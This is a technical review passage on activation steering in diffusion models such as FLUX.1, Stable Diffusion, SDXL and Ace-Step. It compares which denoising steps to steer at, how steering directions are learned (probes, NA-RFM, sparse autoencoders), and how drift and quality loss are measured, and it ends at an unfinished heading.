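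Given these results and the last two rows of the Snoopy table, the step at which a direction is learned is unlikely to explain large differences when steering covers the whole run. It may still matter when steering covers only the late steps, since neither study tested a direction learned at a late step in that setting.

The effect of the intervention site is harder to isolate. Tinaz and colleagues edited image features at the bottleneck, so their edits could work even after the image had stopped drawing much on the text, whereas steering text vectors in FLUX.1 depends on the image still drawing on the text. This could explain why steering works in the middle stage for Tinaz and colleagues but fails at steps 2–3 in FLUX.1, but the two studies also used different architectures and attributes. A proper test would steer the same concept over the same steps in a single model, once in the text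 stream and once in the image stream.

Step spacing also explains some of the apparent disagreement. Halfway through its steps, SD3.5-M has reached only t = 0.75, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 about t = 0.62. FLUX.1-schnell, which by default takes four evenly spaced steps, has reached t = 0.5. Steps 0–1 in the Snoopy experiment therefore cover all of the early stage defined by Tinaz and colleagues and more than half of their middle stage. Mazur and colleagues removed a watercolour style only at "early" steps, and Tinaz and colleagues changed styles best at "middle" steps, yet both edits may have acted around t = 0.6. A four-step model is too coarse to settle this, because its second step goes from t = 0.75 to 0.5.

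### A fair way to measure the influence of steps

A fair comparison first needs a definition of equal strength. Because Euler's method weights each change in velocity by the step size h, every window of steps gets the same total push S if the steering strength inside the window is

α = S / (sum of h over the steps in the window)

In SD3.5-M, the first half of the steps covers only a quarter of the range of t, so steering there must be three times as strong as in the second half to produce an equal push. With DDIM, the change in the noise-to-signal ratio r replaces h. If guidance varies over the run and the vector is added only to the conditional pass, the sum should also include the guidance scale at each step.

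The windows should include the first k steps, the last k steps and single steps, for several values of k, because first-k windows alone can mislead. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, set one unusually large hidden dimension to a chosen size at selected tokens of the video model Wan2.1. The quality score was 82.01 without steering, 82.13 when they steered the first 5 steps, 82.24 for the first 20 and 82.13 for the first 50. This suggests that steering the first 20 steps is best, but the differences are tiny and the longer windows also had a larger total push. A last-k window would show whether steering the late steps lowers quality on its own or only after the early steps have been steered.

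In a run of 40 equal steps, steering at only one step takes 40 times the usual strength to deliver the same total S. That much strength could push the hidden states far outside their normal range, so S should be small enough that steering in the narrowest window still gives ordinary-looking images. Steering at every step except one is a useful check because the strength stays near its usual value.

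Steered and unsteered images should share their starting noise, and each condition needs several seeds. With SHIFT at γ = 250, the CLIP score for Snoopy averaged 14.38 over nine seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.52 between seeds, so the standard error of the average is about 0.5. If the spread was similar in the step test, chance could explain the difference between 18.8 and 18.7, but not the much larger one between 18.8 and 26.5. Applying a random vector of the same length in the same windows shows how much of the change any push of that size would cause.

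For every window, researchers should report both the effect on the target and the change to everything else. They can measure the latter with LPIPS on the same images and with scores for subjects that steering should leave alone. It helps to test each window at several strengths and compare windows at the strengths that produce the same target effect. Otherwise a late window can look selective because it does very little. For example, Tinaz and colleagues' style gain per unit of LPIPS was about the same in the final stage (0.053) as in the middle one (0.055), although the final edits hardly changed the style.

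It also helps to record how much the edit changes the velocity at the step where it is applied. If the velocity barely changes, the intervention site has lost its influence, as appears to happen with the text stream of FLUX.1-schnell. If the velocity changes but the attribute in the final output does not, either later steps removed the change or the edit came too late to affect that attribute. A second set of runs, with strengths adjusted to produce equal changes in velocity, would then measure the latent's sensitivity separately from the site's.

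Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by learning one direction at an early step and another at a late step, then using each in both an early and a late window. They could repeat these four runs for an object and a style, in the text stream and in the image stream. They could also define the windows by noise level and run the model with 20 and 40 steps. If the same range of t remains the most effective, the effect depends on the noise level rather than the step number.

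## Finding a direction when activations change with the noise level

Any test of when to steer needs a direction, which comes from activations recorded at some noise level. The same layer, with the same weights, receives almost pure noise at the first denoising step and an almost clean image at the last. A vector that separates dogs from cats at one of these steps may therefore not separate them at the other.

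*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* measures how quickly activations change in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over a 50-step run. Activations from the first 10 to 15 steps resemble one another, and so do those from the remaining steps, which differ mainly in scale. Reusing one activation for 5 steps, with rescaling, gives an average relative squared error of 4.8%. The error rises to 14.2% for 10 steps and 41.4% for 25.

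The simplest approach is to use one vector for the whole run, as SHIFT does with its first-step vector. This works if the direction stays valid at every step where the layer still influences the image. Using one vector per group of steps allows for larger changes in the direction, but it requires choosing the groups, and in the reinforcement-learning study two groups did hardly better than one. Using one vector per step fits each vector to its noise level, but it requires activations from every level and ties the vectors to one step schedule. Because each vector is estimated separately, errors can also make neighbouring steps push in different directions.

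A sparse autoencoder that covers the whole denoising run gives directions for thousands of features and lets researchers follow a feature over time. It also takes the most compute of the options. In the study of Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating the images took about 11 hours on an A100 graphics card, and training all the autoencoders it compared took about 672 hours.

### Real and generated images disagree at high noise

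Wang and colleagues learn one direction at low noise and reuse it for most of the run. Their method, noise-aligned RFM steering (NA-RFM), steers a model that takes no prompt or class label. The user specifies the target class with example images.

To decide where to learn the direction, they trained linear probes to predict an image's class from a U-Net's activations. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the forward probes, they added noise to labelled photographs and ran the network on the result. For the reverse probes, they recorded activations while a deterministic sampler generated images, and a separate classifier labelled the finished images. The forward probes were more than 80% accurate at low noise but close to chance at high noise, where the reverse probes could still predict the finished image's class.

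The two-point example, with clean values of +1 and −1, shows how this can happen. A deterministic sampler takes every latent above zero to +1, so the sign of the latent predicts the outcome perfectly at every noise level, including pure noise. If we instead add fresh noise to a clean value of +1, the sign of the latent is correct with probability Φ((1 − t)/t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 99% at t = 0.3, 84% at t = 0.5, 60% at t = 0.8 and 50% at t = 1. The sign becomes less reliable because the added noise is independent of the class, whereas the starting noise in a sampling run determines it.

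Reverse trajectories might supply directions for the noisiest steps, but collecting them means generating and labelling many images for each target, which is slow if the model rarely produces the target. A photograph needs only one network evaluation, so Wang and colleagues learn the direction from photographs at low noise and treat the noisiest steps separately.

They also compared forward directions across noise levels. Directions from low noise were well aligned with those from intermediate noise and poorly aligned with those from high noise. They explain this with two classes that follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ and have averages that differ by δ. At a noise-to-signal ratio σ, the direction that best separates the classes is proportional to

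(Σ + σ²·I)⁻¹·δ

Suppose the class averages differ equally along two axes, one with variance 0.1 and the other with variance 10. At σ = 0.2 (t = 0.17), the best direction lies almost entirely along the first axis, where the classes overlap less. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the best direction at σ = 1 (t = 0.5), but 0.75 with the best direction at σ = 10 (t = 0.91), where the noise is so large that both axes separate the classes about equally badly.

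### Building and applying the NA-RFM vector

RFM stands for recursive feature machine, a classifier that learns which directions in its input matter. On CIFAR-10 the construction goes as follows:

1. Take 1,000 photographs per class, add noise up to about t = 0.17, and run the network once on each. Record the activations h of the last encoder block before the bottleneck.
2. Fit a function f(h) that predicts +1 for the target class and −1 for the others. The fit uses kernel ridge regression, which bases each prediction on how close h is to the examples.
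3. Compute the gradient of f at every example, which is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and average the outer products ∇f·∇fᵀ into a matrix M.
4. Measure distances between activations with M, so that differences along important directions count for more. Fit f again and repeat for five rounds.
5. Take the three leading eigenvectors of the final M, flip each if necessary so that it correlates positively with the target class, average them with their eigenvalues as weights, and scale the result to length one.

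The result V stays fixed during sampling. At each steered step, the network runs once normally and once with the block's activation H replaced by

H + w·|H|·V

where |H| is the length of the activation. The push therefore grows and shrinks with the activations, which partly allows for their change in scale over the run. On CIFAR-10, w is 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

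The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions of the clean image:

x̂_0 = x̂_base + s·(x̂_steered − x̂_base)

This amplification has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but uses steered and unsteered passes instead of conditional and unconditional ones. The amplification scale s is 2 on CIFAR-10 and between 4 and 12 on ImageNet. Amplification strengthens the effect without moving the hidden states any further from their usual range. The sampler recomputes the noise from the amplified x̂_0, so the edit affects both terms of the DDIM step.

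In a text-to-image model, this separates steering strength from the guidance scale. Wang and colleagues learned a direction for blurred backgrounds in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran three passes at each step: unconditional, conditional, and conditional with steering. They multiplied the difference between the first two by a guidance scale of 7.5, and the difference made by steering by a separate factor of 4. Background sharpness fell by 27.6% over 100 images. The method needs one more network evaluation per step than guidance alone.

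For the noisiest steps, from t = 1 to about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, NA-RFM adds a correction called noise alignment. It treats the images of a class as Gaussian and computes the best guess at the clean image. This guess starts from the class average and keeps a fraction ν/(ν + σ²) of the latent's deviation from that average along each principal direction, where ν is the variance of the data in that direction. The sampler computes a second guess in the same way from the whole dataset, subtracts it from the first, and adds three times the difference to the predicted clean image. When σ is very large, this pushes the prediction roughly in the direction from the dataset average to the class average. The correction changes the prediction rather than the activations, so it isn't activation steering.

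The main comparison is with TFG, which follows the gradients of an existing classifier at every step. Times are for 16 images with 100 DDIM steps.

| Method | Accuracy | FID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFG | 77.1% | 73.9 | 101.7 s |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 86.0% | 41.9 | 6.9 s |
| Noise alignment only | 62% | 99 | 5.8 s |
| Steering vector only, all steps | 94.8% | 40.3 | 6.8 s |
| NA-RFM | 96.6% | 41.4 | 6.2 s |

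NA-RFM is 16 times faster than TFG because it computes no gradients during sampling. Most of its accuracy comes from the one fixed vector, while the high-noise correction adds 1.8 percentage points and slightly worsens FID. On four ImageNet classes, NA-RFM's accuracy was 75.8% and TFG's was 59.8%, though Wang and colleagues set the strengths separately for each class. On four bird species, three of them absent from the model's training classes, NA-RFM's accuracy was 14.1% and TFG's was 2.2%.

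### How long the vector has to act

Wang and colleagues then applied the vector without the high-noise correction in parts of the CIFAR-10 run. The noise levels in the table are approximate and come from the model's noise schedule. Chance is 10%.

| Steps steered | Range of t | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1 to 0 | 94.3% |
| First 50 | 1 to 0.77 | 24.2% |
| Last 50 | 0.77 to 0 | 90.2% |
| Last 30 | 0.54 to 0 | 75.6% |
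| Last 20 | 0.40 to 0 | 60.8% |
| Last 10 | 0.23 to 0 | 35.2% |

Steering only in a narrow band near the noise level where the direction was learned gave 13.4% accuracy. So steering has to cover a long window, including noise levels far above that one. The level used for learning matters less. Accuracy stayed high for directions learned between t = 0.38 and 0.67 and fell for those learned at t = 0.83.

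The weak result for the first 50 steps has two possible causes. The low-noise direction may be wrong at those steps, as the cosine similarities suggest, or the later steps may remove what the steering added. Steering the same 50 steps with a direction learned from reverse trajectories would help to distinguish the two.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Snoopy experiment, in which steering late steps had no effect. The effective steps in that experiment ran from t = 1 to 0.5, and the last 50 steps here begin at t = 0.77, so the two windows overlap. The two experiments also intervened at different sites.

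Steering below t = 0.23 changed the class in about a quarter of cases, which is more surprising because speciation theory predicts that the class is decided earlier. The classifier may be responding to added texture rather than to a changed object. The full method scored between 96.5% and 97.2% with three different classifiers, but that check doesn't cover steering over short windows.

The intervention site mattered as much as the window. The last encoder block gave 97.9% and a decoder block 95.4%, but the bottleneck, which Kwon and colleagues chose, gave only 47.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry unedited features around the bottleneck and dilute the edit, while an edit to the encoder block passes through both the skip connections and the bottleneck. The bottleneck in this small U-Net also has only 4 × 4 positions. For higher-resolution faces, Wang and colleagues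 steered the bottleneck and reached 96.0% on combinations of gender and age.

### One probe for each layer and step

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* takes its steering vectors from linear classifiers, one for each layer and denoising step. It generates images from prompts that leave an attribute unspecified, such as gender in "a photo of a person". Another classifier labels the finished images, and the linear classifiers learn to predict that label from activations averaged over all positions in the image.

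These are reverse probes, since they use the sampler's own trajectories. Even so, steering begins only at timestep 15, when the probes do clearly better than guessing. Wang and colleagues found class information earlier. The difference may arise because averaging over positions discards the layout of the activations, but the models and attributes also differ.

The researchers steer only the two to four layers with the most accurate probes. These are all self-attention layers, in which image positions exchange information. They also compared steering the same blocks after self-attention and after cross-attention, measuring fairness discrepancy, the distance between the actual mix of attributes and an equal one. For gender, it fell from 0.564 without steering to 0.085 after self-attention but only to 0.365 after cross-attention. For age, it fell from 0.752 to 0.273 after self-attention and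 0.612 after cross-attention. They propose that self-attention works better because the prompt contains no word for the attribute, so the choice has to come from the starting noise, and self-attention then spreads local cues, such as a hairstyle, across the image to form one consistent person.

Steering more layers gives a stronger effect but changes more of the picture. With the prompt "a photo of the USA president", steering SDXL towards Barack Obama succeeded in 91% of 100 images when it used all 70 self-attention layers, 83% with the best 20 and 51% with 20 random ones. The images' similarity to the originals was 0.779, 0.893 and 0.932, respectively.

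*CASteer* (2025) instead builds steering vectors for the output of every cross-attention layer to keep a chosen concept out of the image. The prompt influences the image through these layers, so they are a natural place to remove something the prompt mentions. The results on gender and age suggest that this method would work less well for attributes the prompt doesn't specify.

These results don't show whether per-step vectors work better than one fixed vector. In SHIFT's tests, the two worked equally well. The success of NA-RFM's fixed vector also suggests that a separate vector for each step is often unnecessary.

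### Sparse autoencoders trained at single steps

A sparse autoencoder can learn its features at one noise level or at many. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate one for each stage of the run. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained separate ones at several noise levels of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using photographs with added noise. They checked whether the ten photographs that most strongly activated a feature belonged to the same class. Features matched pet breeds best at about t = 0.13 and the broader categories in Caltech-101 best at about t = 0.36. The features came from a different layer for each dataset, but classifiers trained on a single layer showed the same pattern. The noise level at which a concept has a clean feature may therefore depend on how specific the concept is.

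Separate autoencoders have no features in common, so a researcher who finds "dog" at one step has to search for its counterpart at the next. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, avoided this by training autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that can generate an image in one step. They trained one autoencoder for each of four transformer blocks, on images from 1.5 million prompts. Without further training, the autoencoders also reconstructed activations well when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps and when SDXL, a different network, ran for 20. Most of the active features stayed the same from one step to the next.

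Interventions also transferred, in that adding a feature's direction in part of the picture made the corresponding detail appear there in both models. In SDXL, which uses guidance, Surkov and colleagues add the feature in the conditional pass and subtract it in the unconditional pass. When they added it in both passes, the effects weakened each other, as expected from the guidance formula.

They tested steering with pairs of four-step runs that shared their starting noise and differed in one detail of the prompt, such as a pig instead of a bunny. They moved features from one run into the other and compared how close the image came to the new prompt for a given amount of change. Sparse features did better than single neurons or whole activations in every category of edit except deleting objects, where the object often moved elsewhere. The most useful features for colour, material, background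 and style were in a late decoder block, while those for objects were mostly in the block before it. They didn't run this test on the 20-step model, but they show example images for it.

### One dictionary for all blocks and steps

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single autoencoder with 10,240 features on activations from the same four blocks of SDXL at all 50 steps. A small adapter for each block and a correction that depends on the noise level adjust the activations so that the same feature can represent a concept across blocks and steps. The autoencoder has 28.1 million parameters, compared with 104.9 million for four separate ones.

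The shared features let us track how concepts move during denoising. In the encoder block, the overlap between a concept's five most active features and those at the start of the run fell from 0.746 to 0.485. The overlap also fell in the other three blocks. This is compatible with the stability that Surkov and colleagues found between neighbouring steps, because small changes can add up over a run. For concepts such as trains and horses, features in the encoder block were active early and then faded, while features in a decoder block became more active. A vector taken from one block at an early step may therefore target a representation that later moves largely to another block.

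To erase a concept, Lei and Yao subtract the directions of its ten leading features in each block, scaling each by how active that feature is at that moment. They also limit the average change at each step to 20%. On 142 prompts from I2P, a benchmark for inappropriate content, a nudity detector flagged 59 images from unmodified SDXL and one after erasure. It flagged 16 with the best earlier method in their comparison.

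Lei and Yao could usually remove objects, but the sampler often filled the gap with something related. For example, a horse could become a person with the same outline, which fits the evidence that early steps set the layout. When they erased a green truck, the truck disappeared but the green stayed in the background. Styles weakened but didn't disappear, even with 50 features per block. The styles were mostly gone when Lei and Yao generated images from the prompts they had used to find the features, so much of the difficulty is in choosing the right features.

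Even when all steps share a direction, its effect can differ from step to step. Lei and Yao derive the same kind of recursion as Guo and colleagues, in which the effect of a feature's direction depends on the noise level, the block and the prompt.

### Features with a time course

The autoencoders in the study of Stable Diffusion 1.5, called ReSAE, learn from whole trajectories. They use activations from six points in the 50-step run. A linear rule that predicts each activation from the previous one already explains 67% of the variance at the later five points, so most of what a layer represents carries over. ReSAE is trained on the starting activation and on the parts that the rule fails to predict. Each feature then has a direction φ that changes over the run:

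φ_i = W_i·φ_(i−1) + u_i

The linear rule W_i carries the feature forward, and u_i is what the feature adds at point i. In 64% of features, at least three fifths of the new content enters between two neighbouring points, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the same trajectories without removing the predictable part.

To test whether ReSAE records when a change enters the image, the researchers switched the prompt at one of four points during the run. In 60% of 1,160 runs, the five features that changed most were enough to identify the switch point. The autoencoder without the linear rule achieved 25%, which is chance level.

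It is less clear that this helps with steering. The next table compares directions from several sources, each at the strength that moved the image an LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the original. The gain is the increase in CLIP similarity to the target prompt.

| Source of the directions | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoder for each point | 0.387 | 0.228 to 0.530 |
| ReSAE | 0.337 | 0.195 to 0.489 |
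| Difference of average activations, no autoencoder | 0.319 | 0.157 to 0.486 |
| Autoencoder trained on the first point, reused at all | 0.251 | 0.076 to 0.413 |
| One autoencoder shared by all points | 0.204 | 0.031 to 0.371 |

The intervals overlap widely, and the only clear difference in the study's main comparison was ReSAE's lead over the shared autoencoder. Plain differences of activations did about as well as ReSAE. Surkov and colleagues found a larger advantage for sparse features on edits from the same benchmark, but they steered four blocks of a four-step model, while this test steered one block over 50 steps. These results give little reason to use an autoencoder for steering towards a single known concept. There is more reason to use one for finding out which features a concept involves and when they appear.

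## Cumulative drift and loss of quality

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* compared steering directions at a fixed LPIPS distance from the original image. This makes the comparison fair, but the distance includes everything that steering changed, intended or not. For example, if we steer a picture of a man in a hat to remove the hat, the distance may come from the missing hat, from a new coat and a different street, or from a blurred face.

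Researchers call all of these changes drift. The missing hat is the intended change. The new coat and street are unintended changes to other content, although the picture may still be good. The smeared face suggests that the run has moved outside the range of states seen in training, where the network's predictions are less reliable. Adding a vector always moves the hidden states somewhat outside their usual range, but the network discards them after each step. The damage lasts only if the latent also leaves its usual range.

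### What each measurement picks up

| Measurement | What it responds to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for the target concept | The intended change | Everything else in the image |
| LPIPS outside the target region | Unintended change | Whether the new content looks realistic |
| FID against unsteered images | Any change to the collection of images | Whether the change was intended or harmful |
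| FID against real images | Loss of realism or variety | Damage to a few images, or a swap of one realistic picture for another |
| Aesthetic or production score | Visible or audible flaws | Loss of variety, wrong content |
| Diversity across seeds | Images for one prompt becoming alike | Flaws that differ from image to image |
| Distance between steered and unsteered latents | The total deviation at each step | Whether the deviation is intended, harmless or damaging |

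FID scores need care because papers calculate them against different reference images. Konovalova and colleagues compare steered images with unsteered ones in some tests and with real photographs in others. FID against real photographs can improve while the images get worse in another respect. When the researchers suppressed seven kinds of inappropriate content at once in FLUX.1-dev, this FID improved from 35.83 to 33.76, but the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 30.91 to 28.58.

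FID also depends on which real images are used for comparison. Lee and Lee guided image generators towards 143 bird species with a classifier. Even successful guidance tends to raise FID against all of ImageNet, because birds vary less than ImageNet does, so they also computed FID against real photographs of the birds. Under strong guidance, DiT, which predicts noise, reached a classifier accuracy of 29.6%, compared with 26.0% for JiT-H, which predicts the clean sample. But DiT's birds had similar poses and dark backgrounds, and their FID against real birds was worse (36.7, compared with 30.6 for JiT-H).

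Finished images can't show when a deviation appeared during sampling, but measurements on the latents can. *The Velocity Deficit* (2026) tracks how far the distribution of latents is from real data during unsteered runs of flow models. The latents fell short of the data, and a correction brought them 28.2% closer four fifths of the way through. Steered runs therefore need an unsteered baseline, because steering doesn't cause all of their distance from real data.

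### Dose and response in an image model

Konovalova and colleagues measured how intended and unintended change grow with steering strength. They steered FLUX.1-schnell to remove glasses, hats or smiles. For each object, two annotators who didn't know which images were steered judged whether it was still present in 120 images. The researchers also compared everything outside the object with the unsteered image from the same prompt and seed, using LPIPS and the similarity of features from DINOv2, an image encoder. The table shows averages over the three objects.

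| Measurement | No steering | γ = 10 | γ = 20 | γ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object still present | 85.0% | 79.5% | 72.1% | 49.1% |
| LPIPS outside the object | 0 | 0.273 | 0.424 | 0.535 |
| DINOv2 similarity outside the object | 1 | 0.782 | 0.652 | 0.539 |

In these results, weak steering changes the image more, relative to the reduction in objects, than strong steering does. The first increment, from no steering to γ = 10, produces half of the total LPIPS change but only 15% of the total reduction in objects. The last increment, from 20 to 30, produces about a fifth of the LPIPS change and almost two thirds of the reduction.

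One reason may be that the method also steers the pooled text embedding. In the Snoopy experiment, steering only this embedding gave an FID of 15.7 between steered and unsteered dogs, and adding block vectors raised it to 28.7 at γ = 10 and 41.1 at γ = 25. Another possible reason is that even weak steering at an early step can give a sample a different layout, as in the two-mode example. LPIPS distance also levels off in practice, because it is limited even between unrelated pictures.

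Steering can change much of a picture long before the usual quality scores get worse, so a large change does not by itself show that the picture became less realistic. When Konovalova and colleagues erased nudity without the prompt-dependent gate, raising the strength from 25 to 35 cut the number of nudity detections from 112 to 52, compared with 612 without steering. On 5,000 ordinary captions, the same increase raised FID against real photographs only from 32.2 to 32.5 (31.6 without steering), while the CLIP score for caption match fell from 31.4 to 30.8.

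### Little loss of quality in music

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* tested quality directly in Ace-Step, a text-to-music flow model. The researchers first looked for the layers that control musical concepts. They ran the model on one prompt, stored the keys and values of one cross-attention layer, and inserted them into a run with a contrasting prompt, such as one asking for a male voice instead of a female one. Two of the 24 layers accounted for most of the effect.

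They then steered nine concepts, including piano, tempo and the singer's gender, on 100 prompts with 30 denoising steps. They added the vectors only in the conditional pass, at a guidance scale of 5. They tested each method at 15 strengths in each direction. The maximum strength was the one at which the steered clip was as far from the original as a clip made from a changed prompt. They measured this distance with LPAPS, an audio counterpart of LPIPS. Every method therefore reached about the same maximum distance.

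Production Quality is an automatic rating of a recording's clarity and fidelity on a scale of 1 to 10. Unsteered clips scored 7.40, and the table shows the change from that score when steering added a concept. The table leaves out mood because a happier mood affects the rating directly. AUSteer is a variant that keeps only the dimensions where the difference between paired prompts nearly always has the same sign.

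| Share of maximum strength | Mean difference, all layers | Mean difference, two layers | AUSteer, all layers | AUSteer, two layers | Sparse autoencoder, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.028 | +0.024 | +0.008 | +0.030 | +0.046 |
| 60% | −0.051 | +0.049 | −0.090 | +0.015 | +0.045 |
| 100% | −0.047 | +0.096 | −0.154 | −0.010 | +0.030 |

The largest loss, about 2% of the baseline, occurs with AUSteer at all layers. No two-layer version loses more than 0.01 points.

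One of the researchers' two explanations is that a normalisation layer follows each steered attention block and rescales the altered activations towards the statistics seen in training. This can correct the activations' size but not their direction, which may still be unfamiliar to the model. Normalisation also follows the blocks when all 24 layers are steered, so it can't explain why steering only two did less harm.

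The second explanation, the limit on strength, seems more important. The range ends at the distance an ordinary prompt change would produce, and the researchers expect larger losses of quality beyond it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the LPIPS figures from FLUX.1-schnell, because the steered music also moved far from the original but kept about the same technical quality.

Restricting steering to two layers also improved the edit itself. Mean-difference vectors increased the match with the target concept by 39% more when applied to two layers than to all 24, averaged over the range of distances from the original. In a listening study, 32 people compared how well the two versions introduced the concept without breaking the music. They preferred the two-layer version in 47% of comparisons and the all-layer version in 15%. For piano and violin together, the concept-gain score was 0.094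 with two layers and 0.048 with all 24. Unwanted changes can therefore add up across layers within a single denoising step, as well as from step to step.

### A learned edit that acts late

*SteeringDiffusion* learns its edit from examples of a painting style. The original U-Net stays frozen. A small network turns the prompt's embedding into a code of 16 numbers, and linear layers turn the code into two vectors, g and b, for each of nine blocks in the middle and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The edit to a hidden state h is

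s·f(t)·(g·norm(h) + b)

The vector b acts like a steering vector that depends on the prompt, while g rescales each channel of the normalised state. The user sets the overall strength s, and s = 0 gives exactly the unsteered model. The gate f(t) is close to 0 at early steps and rises towards the end, so the edit mostly affects texture and style. Training with the ordinary noise-prediction loss on about 250 images per style takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

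The main comparison is with LoRA, which learns a small update to the network's weights. At a CLIP similarity of 0.93 to the unsteered image, the learned edit raised similarity to the target style by 0.024 and LoRA raised it by 0.017. Across four styles, each increase in the strength s strengthened the style and reduced similarity to the original. In contrast, a variant of LoRA lost style at high strength. Its style gain fell from 0.035 to 0.027 while LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, rose from 0.377 to 0.489, so the image kept changing after the style gain had peaked.

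An edit can respond smoothly to steering strength and still have side effects. On SDXL, the strongest setting for Japanese woodblock prints reduced similarity to the original to 0.698 and weakened the match with the prompt. The study has no human ratings. Its ablation supports the late gate, since steering without the gate disrupted content and made the response uneven at high strengths. However, the ablation concerns painting styles, for which early edits are a poor choice anyway.

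The researchers also used an inversion test to probe the trajectory. They generated a steered image, ran DDIM backwards to estimate its starting noise, and took the cosine similarity between the estimate and the actual noise. Across seven steering strengths and 553 combinations of prompt and seed, the similarity's rank correlations with the perceptual measures were above 0.65 in absolute value, but at any single strength they fell below 0.12. The researchers conclude that the test captures something about the trajectory that the image measures don't. The low correlations also mean that the test mainly reflects steering strength and can't identify which images at a given strength went wrong.

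In the one-mode example, running the sampler backwards divides a change in the finished sample by the width of the data. A change of 0.1 becomes a change of 1 in the starting noise if the width is 0.1, but only 0.03 if the width is 3. So the test is most sensitive to changes in directions where real data hardly vary, and these changes are the most likely to look wrong. But a different, equally realistic picture also comes from different noise, so a low similarity could mean either an unintended change or a loss of realism. The length of the recovered noise might help distinguish the two, because ordinary noise in many dimensions has a nearly constant length, but cosine similarity ignores length.

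### The cumulative guidance error bound

Lee and Lee's bound concerns gradient guidance, which computes each push by applying a scoring function, such as a classifier, to the network's current estimate of the clean image. An error in the estimate therefore causes an error in the push.

Let δ be the size of the network's error in whatever it predicts. The conversions between noise, velocity and clean sample give the resulting error in the clean-image estimate: δ·t/(1 − t) for a network that predicts noise, δ·t for velocity and δ for the clean sample. Adding these up from a starting noise level T down to 0, with δ constant, gives

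noise: δ·(ln(1/(1 − T)) − T)

velocity: δ·T²/2

clean sample: δ·T

Each total also has a factor for the strength of the guidance and for how quickly its gradient changes. With δ = 1 the sums are:

| Starting noise level T | Noise prediction | Velocity prediction | Clean-sample prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 3.62 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 5.91 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

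For noise prediction, each tenfold reduction in the signal left in the starting latent adds about 2.3 to the logarithm. The logarithm depends on the starting noise level, so taking more steps from the same start doesn't increase it. Velocity prediction has the smallest total if δ is equal for all three, but Lee and Lee argue that δ is smaller for clean-sample prediction because noise fills every dimension of the latent, while images occupy far fewer.

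One experiment compared small networks that differed only in whether they predicted the clean sample, the velocity or the noise. The data lay close to two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. Under strong guidance, 93.3% of samples stayed close to the lines with clean-sample prediction, 21.5% with velocity prediction and 0.5% with noise prediction. In the bird experiment, at the same classifier accuracy of about 26.6%, FID against real birds was 32.9 for the clean-sample model JiT-H, 34.7 for a velocity model and 38.1 for the noise model DiT. This comparison is less controlled, because JiT-H is larger and works on pixels, while the other two models work on compressed latents.

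The bound doesn't apply directly to activation steering, because a fixed steering vector involves no scoring function and so can't be misdirected by an error in the clean-image estimate. The conversion factor still applies. If an edit changes the predicted noise by one unit, the estimated clean image moves by 9 units at t = 0.9 and by 99 at t = 0.99. Early steering might therefore be riskier in noise-predicting models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 than in velocity models such as FLUX.1, where the factor never exceeds 1. This depends on how much a given vector changes the output at each noise level, which the bound doesn't specify.

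### Remedies and what each one corrects

Konovalova and colleagues restore each text token's original length, which prevents steering from inflating the activations and limits how far it can turn them. A vector at right angles to the token turns it by 45 degrees if the two are equally long and by 72 degrees if the vector is three times as long, but never by more than 90. The token can still end up pointing mostly along the steering vector, so its activation may be unlike those the model normally processes even if its length is correct. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that, in language models, two methods that both preserve length damage the output to different degrees, and that strict preservation can do considerable harm at high steering strength.

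Another approach sets the length of the steering vector in proportion to that of the activations. Wang and colleagues use the current activation, whereas *D-Scope* (2026) uses the typical length in unsteered runs at the same block and step. The difference could matter over a long run, because if earlier steering has lengthened the activations, Wang and colleagues' rule also lengthens the next steering vector, while *D-Scope*'s does not.

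Capping the steering strength limits each edit and protects against extreme cases, but moderate edits can still add up. Konovalova and colleagues cap the part of the strength that depends on how closely the prompt matches the concept. In their examples without the cap, erasing nudity could also erase the person. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) blends each hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. On FLUX.1-dev, it keeps the blending weight between 0 and 1 to reduce garbled images, so the result always lies between the original state and the reconstruction.

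A gate reduces steering where the prompt or hidden states give little sign of the concept. For nudity, ungated steering at strength 25 left 112 detections and raised FID on ordinary captions by 0.53. Steering with both the prompt gate and the classifier left 105 detections and raised FID by 0.28. In a separate test at the attention output, adding the classifier at the same base strength cut detections from 230 to 122 and FID from 71.1 to 68.7. The classifier can also increase the strength, so it does more than hold steering back. (Elsewhere the paper gives an FID of 33.9 for what appears to be the same classifier run, so the difference between the two runs is more informative than their absolute values.)

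The Snoopy results are less favourable to gating. With the gate, the FID between steered and unsteered dog images was 64.9. An ungated run gave an FID of 41.1 and lowered the Snoopy score almost as far, to 16.7 compared with 15.0 with the gate. The higher FID with gating is hard to reconcile with the gate's very low median strength on prompts about other subjects, and some other difference in settings may be responsible.

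Stopping the steering early lets the later steps remove some of the excess. In the bottleneck experiments of Kwon and colleagues, images deteriorated when editing went on too long. In FLUX.1-schnell, however, stopping halfway made almost no difference, because the late vectors had no effect. *SteeringDiffusion* starts steering late, which protects the layout but leaves fewer steps to correct the result. Adaptive schedules vary the steering strength during the run.

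### Growth over steps or too large an edit at each step

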